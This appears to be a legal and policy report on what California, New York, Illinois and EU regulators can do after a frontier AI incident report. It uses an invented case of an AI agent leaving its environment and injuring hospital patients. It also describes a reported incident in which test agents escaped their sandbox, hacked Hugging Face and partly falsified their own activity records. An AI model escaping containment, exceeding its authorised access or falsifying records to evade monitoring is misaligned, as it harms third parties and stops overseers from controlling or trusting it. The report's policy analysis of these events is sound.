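# What Regulators Can Do After a Frontier AI Incident Report

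## What is a follow-up power, and when does it arise?

A frontier AI incident report is a notice that a developer of highly capable AI models sends to a government authority after something goes seriously wrong with one of them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require such reports. A follow-up power is anything the law lets the authority do because of a report, from asking the developer a question to ordering it to fix the fault.

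The three state laws share most of their vocabulary. They cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and the frontier developers that train them. A large developer is one whose yearly revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers have had to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) since January 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* names the state's emergency management agency and attorney general as recipients. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January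 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models, to report incidents to the AI Office. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

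California's legislators justified the reporting duty by saying that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislators reused much of that passage but kept only the reference to monitoring. These statements of purpose create no powers, so an authority that wants to respond must find the power to do so elsewhere in the statute or in another one.

### From reading a report to ordering a fix

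Suppose a developer files the following report. It is invented, but it contains everything the state laws require: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

> On 9 February 2027 one of our released models, which our engineers were running as an agent on a maintenance task, left its assigned computing environment and entered a hospital's network. It disrupted the hospital's medication and scheduling systems for about six hours. Two patients received wrong doses, were injured and have had to stay in hospital longer. We have stopped the agent. We are reporting a loss of control of a frontier model that caused bodily injury. The incident was associated with internal use.

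An official who reads this report learns that two people are hurt but almost nothing about why. The mildest response is to review the report and file it. The official can also call the developer and ask how the agent got out, or whether other copies are doing the same task. If the developer will not answer, the authority needs a way to compel an answer. In the United States that is usually an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that the authority can issue before any lawsuit and a court can enforce. Documents contain only what the developer wrote down, so the authority may also want to inspect the logs on site or test the model itself.

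The authority might also refer the report to another authority that can investigate or sue. If more hospitals could be at risk, it might warn the public, or send companies across the industry an advisory (a non-binding warning) or a directive (a binding instruction). It might order the developer to repair the fault, or to keep the model offline until it has. Finally, it might impose a penalty.

The steps are listed roughly in order of increasing force. A public warning, for example, binds nobody but could still cost a developer more than a fine. The table shows what to look for in a statute at each step.

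| Step | Who usually decides | Trigger to look for | Does it bind? | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the report | The agency that receives it | Arrival of a report | No | Little to contest |
| Ask for more | Agency staff | Often none beyond the report | Only if the statute adds a duty to answer | Decline to answer |
| Compel answers | Agency head or attorney general | A suspected violation, or a general power of inquiry | Yes | Ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand |
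| Inspect or test | The agency, sometimes with outside experts | Suspected risk, or inadequate answers | Yes, within the stated scope | Challenge the decision or its scope in court |
| Refer | The agency | Usually the agency's own judgment | No | Invoke limits on sharing confidential material |
| Warn the public | The agency | A finding of danger, or none | No | Object that the warning reveals secrets or is false |
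| Instruct the industry | An agency with rule-making or emergency powers | A risk that other companies share | Advisory no, directive yes | Seek court review of a directive |
| Order a fix | An agency or a court | A violation, or a serious continuing risk | Yes | Hearing, appeal, request to suspend the order |
| Penalise | A court or an agency | A violation of law | Yes | Defend the case, then appeal |

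All three state laws provide that the authorities "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from members of the public, so a hospital employee who submits a report has no assurance that anyone will act on it. An incident is not in itself a breach of the law and does not by itself trigger a penalty. A developer can lose control of a model, report it on time and not have violated the reporting statute.

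When an authority can act also depends on the source of its power. An express power is granted by the frontier AI law itself. A general power is one the authority already holds under other law, such as a consumer protection statute. An attorney general with a general power of inquiry may be able to start from a newspaper article. Express follow-up powers mostly require an incident report, and whether one arrives depends first on how the developer interprets the reporting threshold.

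### What a developer must report

California, New York and Illinois use the same term, critical safety incident, and define it in the same four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
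4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three kinds: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or commits a crime such as assault or theft; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

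The hospital report qualifies as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. Two patients are enough, since that category has no minimum number of victims. A developer's lawyers might still argue that the agent had merely done its task badly, or that a nurse's error caused the wrong doses, because none of the three statutes defines "loss of control". If the same agent had shut down the same systems for the same six hours and nobody had been hurt, the developer would probably have had nothing to report. Property damage below the catastrophic level does not count either. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, in California's *Labor Code section 1107*, that includes theft of model weights that damages property, but that definition does not trigger reports.

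The EU definition turns entirely on harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in draft guidance, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
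- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than the American list in most respects, because it covers indirect causes, rights violations and property damage with no billion-dollar minimum. But it has no equivalent to the deception category, which can apply before anyone suffers harm.

The two injured patients would probably satisfy it. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft counts a condition that requires or prolongs a hospital stay as serious harm to health. The Commission wrote that draft for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in certain regulated products and sensitive uses. Another firm, Freshfields, points out that the draft does not address the separate duty on providers of models with systemic risk. Applying the same reading to that duty is reasonable but not certain. The six-hour outage is a weaker ground, because the disruption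 must be irreversible as well as serious.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 2027 | DFS office | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief |
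| EU, models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity | The provider becomes aware of the incident |
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | At once when a causal link is established or likely; 15 days at most, less for the gravest cases | The provider, or in some cases the user, becomes aware of the incident |

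The fourth row comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model providers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough. The law firm BCLP puts the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach at five days. The last row is the rule in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks products, including AI systems, and can restrict or recall them.

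All three state laws also require a faster report when a developer finds people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. The developer then has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, which may be the police. If the hospital agent had still been running, a police department might have known about it two weeks before Cal OES.

The regimes also differ in how much a report contains. A state report can contain as little as the hospital example, and a developer that later learns more "may" amend it but doesn't have to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the EU code must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any corrective action. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An American agency would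 have to ask for most of this information, so the second and third steps on the ladder matter more in the United States than in the EU.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented real case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but they reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Nobody had instructed them to attack another company.

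Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff linked the activity to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face published a 23-page report later that month (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission,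 but according to OpenAI the significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July.

The scale of the incident became clear only after OpenAI gave outside investigators access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

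OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The terms also excluded the company's investigation process and planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting. They described the agents' behavior in detail and were fairly candid about the gaps in their work, but they could not resolve what Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, speaking to Mission Local, called the "open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A regulator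 with power to compel answers would probably start with that question.

Soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the shared definition to assess whether any US law required a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the deception category remained. They thought its first element was arguable, since the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They also thought it was arguable that the evaluation exception did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

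The August findings strengthen the case for the first element. Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own activity and that some had succeeded on a small scale. For the risk element, someone would still have to show that this incident revealed a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, even though an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of catastrophic incident. Some press accounts oversimplify the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the deception category.

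Arnold and Llerena object that the test is circular. A developer owes the government a report only after establishing that its model was deceptive and that the deception points to greater danger, but the government would need a report to find those things out. They propose that developers report unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The Hugging Face break-in would easily meet that test. Cal OES told state lawmakers in August that the incident fell below the existing threshold, but California's attorney general opened an investigation anyway.

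## What can California's emergency office do with a report?

Cal OES must review a developer's incident report and may share it with other parts of government, but SB 53's incident-reporting section (Business and Professions Code section 22757.13) gives the office almost no express power over the developer. An older law lets Cal OES warn people about a cyberattack, and the Governor could use emergency powers in a catastrophe.

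### The powers in section 22757.13

The section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only the four items in the hospital report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it was linked to internal use. The developer supplied them in six sentences and didn't have to name the model or the hospital. If it discovered the incident on 9 February 2027, it would have until 24 February to file through the online portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The center, known as Cal-CSIC, is the Cal OES unit that coordinates the state's cybersecurity work.

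Cal OES then has to review the report, but the section sets no deadline for the review and requires no written finding or reply. The reviewer would probably want answers to questions like those Arnold and Llerena listed after the Hugging Face break-in: how hard it was for the agent to get out of its environment, what instructions and incentives it had, how long the developer took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and whether any of the harm is continuing.

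Cal OES can ask the developer for more information, but the developer doesn't have to answer. The section's only provision for further information is the option to amend a report. It doesn't authorise Cal OES to issue subpoenas, inspect the developer's logs, test its model, order a repair, take a model offline or impose a fine. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, concluded that the office "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior". If the developer does answer, SB 53 prohibits it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an answer about two injured patients might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

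Referral is the only significant follow-up power that Cal OES expressly has. It may send an incident report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". For example, it could send the hospital report to the FBI or the state's health department. It could probably also send it to the Attorney General, whose office can seek civil penalties for violations of SB 53. Cal OES must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but it still decides whether to send the report.

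The list of recipients doesn't include other AI developers, local governments, foreign regulators or the victims of the incident, so Cal OES could not rely on this provision to send the report to the hospital whose network the agent entered. Recipients have no duty to do anything with the report. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a report stays in an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

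### What stays confidential

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that lets anyone request documents from state agencies, so a journalist, an injured patient or the hospital's own lawyers could not get the developer's report through a records request. The exemption removes a duty to release the report, but it doesn't by itself stop Cal OES from telling people about a danger the report describes.

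The public will instead get a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of required reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The hospital incident would therefore first appear in January 2028, perhaps only as part of a total. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As CalMatters pointed out, readers won't learn which models were involved. Cal OES also has a practical reason to include little detail. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, as publicly known frontier developers. There may be more now, but in so small an industry even a brief description of a hospital incident could identify the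 company.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Access to these summaries is stricter than access to incident reports, and only staff with a "specific need to know" may see them. The summaries could help an investigator after an incident, for example if the hospital agent's developer had recently assessed the risk of its agents escaping control as negligible. However, the referral provision covers only incident reports and whistleblower reports, so Cal OES has no express authority to send a summary to the Attorney General along with the incident report.

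The need-to-know rule might even apply to the hospital report. It covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", and the developer has marked this incident as associated with internal use. A narrower reading is more natural because the rule appears in the subdivision on risk summaries, but Cal OES's lawyers would have to choose between the two readings. Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing "confusing", since assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

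### A power to make regulations, on one subject

Cal OES may adopt regulations under the section only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated document complies with the state section by following it. If the document stops meeting these conditions, Cal OES must revoke the regulation.

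The designated document does not have to require reports to California, so if Cal OES designates a federal scheme, it could stop receiving reports from every developer that opts into it. Cal OES cannot use this power to lower the reporting threshold, add a fifth item to the form or make developers answer questions.

A strict federal law could help indirectly. If Cal OES designated a law that required developers to answer follow-up questions as part of incident reporting, a developer that opted in and then refused to answer would violate SB 53. But opting in would be voluntary, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for Cal OES to designate.

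### Can Cal OES warn people anyway?

Cal OES can issue a warning without relying on SB 53. *Government Code section 8586.5* (Public.Law), which predates SB 53, requires Cal-CSIC to "provide warnings of cyberattacks" to government agencies and nongovernmental partners, assess risks to critical infrastructure, and support organisations trying to protect their networks. A 2025 law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025) amended this section to deal with AI, and a later copy at Counsel Stack still contains the duty to warn. Cal OES already posts Cal-CSIC's advisories and bulletins online.

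In the hospital case, Cal-CSIC could send other hospitals a nonbinding advisory on the weakness the agent exploited and how to fix it. The developer's report doesn't describe the weakness, so Cal-CSIC would first have to find out what it was. The hospital might know. The advisory might not name the developer, because Cal-CSIC must preserve "business confidentiality" when it shares information.

It is legally unclear whether an accident by an AI agent counts as a "cyberattack" when no human intended an attack. SB 53 suggests that it can, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Even so, Cal-CSIC's duty to warn would not cover every critical safety incident. For example, it would be hard to apply if a model lost control of laboratory equipment and injured two technicians without breaking into any system.

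Cal-CSIC's membership may matter as much as its formal powers. Its members include representatives of the Attorney General's office, the California Health and Human Services Agency, the Highway Patrol and the FBI. Several of the bodies that might act on a referral therefore already work with the unit that handles the reports. However, section 22757.13 doesn't entitle them to read the reports.

It is less clear whether Cal OES could compel a developer to answer. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11180*, the "head of each department" may investigate subjects within the department's jurisdiction. Their powers under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* include issuing subpoenas, asking written questions and inspecting records. If these sections covered Cal OES, the agency could do most of the fact-gathering that SB 53 does not provide for.

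The subpoena provisions refer to the head of a "department", but the statute that establishes Cal OES, in the copy at Counsel Stack, gives its director the powers of "a head of an office". By contrast, LegalFix's *CA Health & Safety Code § 127010* (2019) gives the director of a state health office the powers of a department head and cites the chapter that contains the subpoena provisions. A court could infer from this difference that Cal OES's director lacks those powers. It could also read "department" broadly enough to include an office and decide that the duty to review incident reports brings frontier AI within Cal OES's jurisdiction. A developer that received a subpoena from Cal OES would have a reasonable argument for asking a court to cancel it.

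The California Emergency Services Act, which provides for Cal OES, also gives the Governor emergency powers. Justia's *Article 3. Powers Of The Governor* (2010), an older version of the code, says the Governor's orders and regulations under the Act have "the force and effect of law". An AI incident that shut down hospitals across the state might justify such an order, but two injuries and a six-hour outage at one hospital almost certainly would not. In either case, the decision would belong to the Governor.

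### The dispute over the Hugging Face incident

The reporting system had its first public test at a state Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026. By then, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got into outside companies' systems without permission. Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director in charge of homeland security, told lawmakers that the companies had disclosed all of this voluntarily.

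CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an automated transcript of the hearing, shows that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Snow avoided the question, replying that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". The yearly report due on 1 January may provide the first official answer.

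Snow did not explain which of the four categories he had considered. Arnold and Llerena had already pointed out that only deception could plausibly apply, but neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned it in their exchange. Bauer-Kahan spoke of 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, not the loss-of-control category. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing paper for the hearing, also left out deception and wrongly described the reporting duty as limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

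Snow may still have been right, because the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is hard to meet. Arnold and Llerena accepted that a model able to hack on its own could do more damage, but they noted that the same is true of most improvements in AI capability. If greater capability were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. They also doubted that using every available means to solve a task was necessarily deception. They concluded in July that coverage was unclear. Cal OES was more definite in August, although Wijk and colleagues did not publish the most detailed evidence until later that month. John Lindsay, OpenAI's witness at the hearing, declined to give a definite legal classification before the company had finished its investigation.

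Section 22757.13 does not make Cal OES's opinion binding. The developer must decide whether an incident qualifies, and if the Attorney General sued over a missing report, a court would decide whether the developer had been wrong. But a company has little reason to file if Cal OES has told it that an incident is below the threshold.

Cal OES later defended its position on broader grounds, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company. That description is fair, since three of the law's four categories require actual harm, but it doesn't explain why the fourth category did not cover this incident.

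Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in the information available to the state, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. She didn't offer evidence that any company had broken the law. She then complained about the threshold. A high threshold could leave the portal empty even if every company complied. Outsiders can't tell whether companies are failing to report or have nothing they must report, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES would not say whether it had any.

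SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models that are not frontier models, however serious the harm. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, testified that one of those models was not a frontier model.

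The hearing also suggested that Cal OES was still working out how to respond to a qualifying report, seven months after the reporting duty took effect. Snow said that Cal-CSIC had briefed developers on their obligations after the summer's incidents and was writing standard procedures to give the state "clear response options". Bauer-Kahan told him that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more helpful than anything the state received under SB 53. The Attorney General did not need a report to act. In November, he sued OpenAI over the incident, calling its conduct a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

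### What earlier versions would have done

Two months before SB 53 passed, a draft would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes that draft and the committee's proposed amendments. The reporting duty shrank between that draft and the final law.

| Subject | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed |
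|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | No need to show greater catastrophic risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
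| People killed or seriously injured in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Regulations | Attorney General could update which developers the law covers | Cal OES may designate equivalent federal rules |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030, under the committee's amendments | None |

The Hugging Face incident would have been much more likely to qualify under the July draft. The evidence that agents falsified records might have been enough for the deception category, without any argument about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could still have tried to invoke the exception for evaluations. The loss-of-control category might also have applied. According to the briefing paper for the August hearing, the models had taken over outside computing resources during the attack, which arguably damaged someone's property rights.

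The hospital report would have qualified under either version. The July draft would have sent it directly to the Attorney General, whose office already investigates companies under other laws, though the draft gave that office no new power to question a developer or order a fix. Under the final version, someone at Cal OES has to decide to refer the report to the Attorney General.

The September *SB 53* analysis (2025) by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and lists the cuts, including the new requirement of actual harm for some categories. It doesn't list the switch from the Attorney General to Cal OES. According to another CalMatters transcript, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said at the September hearing only that he had worked out the late amendments with stakeholders "including the administration". One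 argument for the switch is that Cal OES coordinates emergencies and has cybersecurity staff, so it could in principle warn other potential victims faster than a law enforcement office could. But Cal OES had little power of its own to investigate, and the law didn't give it any.

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, went much further. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that safeguards should be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

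Most of these duties would have applied before an incident, but they would also have changed what the state could do afterwards. An official with the hospital report could have asked whether the developer's protocol was adequate, whether an auditor had examined it and whether the model should have been in use at all. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but does not set standards for its contents.

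Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress when he spoke, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had "multiple state pathways" for action. The article doesn't quote him on which pathway would have applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, argued more modestly that the state could already have started to set up mandatory audits.

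Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and make recommendations to the Legislature. But that review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can't change that definition by regulation, so only the Legislature can lower the threshold that kept the Hugging Face incident out of the portal.

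## What do New York and Illinois allow their agencies to do?

Both states go further than California. New York lets its office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) make rules, and the office could use them to demand more information after an incident. In Illinois, developers report directly to both the attorney general and the emergency agency, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. But neither law expressly authorises the agency that receives a report to issue a subpoena, inspect a developer's systems or order a repair.

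### New York's office and where it can send a report

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending bill, S8828, which replaced the original text with one modelled on SB 53. The new text forms sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law.

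The DFS office, officially the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), reports to the superintendent of financial services, who heads the department. Hochul proposed it in January (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026), and it is still very new. On 21 September, a little over three months before the law takes effect, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would join as deputy director.

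Like Cal OES, the office has no deadline for reviewing a report and doesn't have to reply. But it has much more freedom to share reports. SB 53 lists the permitted recipients, while New York's act lets the office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. These could include a city health department or Cal OES, but not a private hospital. They could arguably include a foreign regulator too, because the act doesn't define the phrase.

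The act suggests that the office weigh how severe the incident was, whether risks are continuing, what other legal obligations apply, whether agencies need to coordinate and what information is available. The office "may" also consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, while Cal OES must "strongly consider" them, so New York's officials have less reason to hesitate.

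The office must also consider sending reports to the state attorney general "as appropriate". This duty would be hard to enforce, since the act doesn't require the office to record its decision and outsiders can't see the reports. Still, it makes referral a routine question for whoever reviews a report.

New York's sharing power also covers the summaries that large developers file about catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Suppose the developer in the hospital example had told the office in a January summary that its agents were very unlikely to escape control. The office could send that summary to the attorney general with the February incident report. Cal OES has no express authority to do the same.

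Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and they stay exempt after the office passes them on. But an agency in another state would have to apply its own records law, which might be less protective. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help other states learn about an incident sooner but would not give them new power over the developer.

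New York, like California, can designate federal reporting rules as a substitute for its own, but a developer that opts for the federal rules must send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities. The office would therefore keep receiving reports, while Cal OES might not.

### Registration and the $1,000-a-day penalty

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. Large developers also share the cost of running the office. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to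 Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register.

After an incident, the contacts are the most useful part of the statement. They must be responsible for "receiving inquiries" about the act from the office or other government bodies, so an official who has the hospital report would know whom to call. But the act doesn't require the contact, or anyone else at the company, to answer.

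The act doesn't let the office refuse, suspend or cancel a registration, even though registration resembles a licence. If a developer fails to file a statement or to correct false information, the office can hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 a day. It can also recover unpaid fees. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large developer's yearly revenue. The attorney general could seek considerably more, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, includes a missing disclosure statement among the violations that carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

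The office might try to get information about incidents through registration. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could add a question about recent incidents. A new incident might then count as a material change that requires an updated statement. A false answer could cost the developer $1,000 a day until the developer corrected it. A developer would object that the act lists only corporate details, ownership and contacts. The office's power to make rules is a safer basis for the same request.

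### Could a rule make developers answer questions?

New York's office can probably require developers to answer questions after an incident, at least in writing. Under Section 1429, it can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. One example listed in the section is "post-critical safety incident information". Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this broad authority with California's law, and Wiley also reads it as potentially allowing regulations on post-incident information.

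Permission to "consider" a requirement seems to include permission to impose it, though a developer could argue otherwise. An agency doesn't need a statute's permission to consider something, and the statute's previous sentence already authorises rules.

The simplest rule would require a second report, perhaps 30 days after the first, explaining what caused the incident, how long the developer took to notice it, which other systems were at risk and what the developer had changed. That would fill most of the gaps in the hospital report. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar sequence for cases where detailed reporting would interfere with the emergency response. They suggest a simple notice first, then a fuller report after the event or when officials request it.

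A rule requiring developers to answer any questions officials later send would be easier to challenge. The office could argue that a written answer is a kind of report. The developer could reply that a reporting requirement has to be a general rule known in advance, not a list of questions aimed at one company. The office would have a stronger case if its rule named the subjects it might ask about and set a deadline for answers.

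If a large developer ignored such a rule, the attorney general could sue it for failing to transmit a document required under the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer might dispute whether a document required by a rule is required "under this article", but the article itself would authorize the rule. The penalty section doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so although they must also report incidents, the act sets no penalty if they don't.

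Under such a rule, the office would still depend on the developer's account. The phrase "reporting or publication requirements" would be much harder to read as authority to question engineers under oath, enter a data centre or copy logs. In the Hugging Face case, the outside investigators needed the agents' own records to work out how many of them had joined the attack. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have both rulemaking authority and investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until after a serious event. New York's office has express authority only to make rules.

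The office might, however, be able to require reports on incidents below the statutory threshold, an option Cal OES doesn't have. It can't rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident, but its list of possible reporting requirements is "not limited to" information about such incidents. It could try to create a separate duty to report incidents such as an agent escaping a test environment and entering another company's network, even if nobody is hurt. That duty would cover the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would argue that the legislature chose a high threshold and that an agency can't undo that choice, and a court might agree.

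The reference to publication could matter as much as the reference to reporting, because the office could require a developer to publish its own account of an incident, with exceptions for trade secrets and security. The public would then learn something about the event while the original report stayed confidential.

All of this depends on rules that the office has not made yet. Neither Spangler's account of the office in September nor EconoTimes' in November mentions a proposed rule. If none is in force by February 2027, the developer in the hospital example will have to give New York only the four items on the basic form. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to go further by giving regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models and by requiring independent audits.

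### Does DFS already have the power to investigate?

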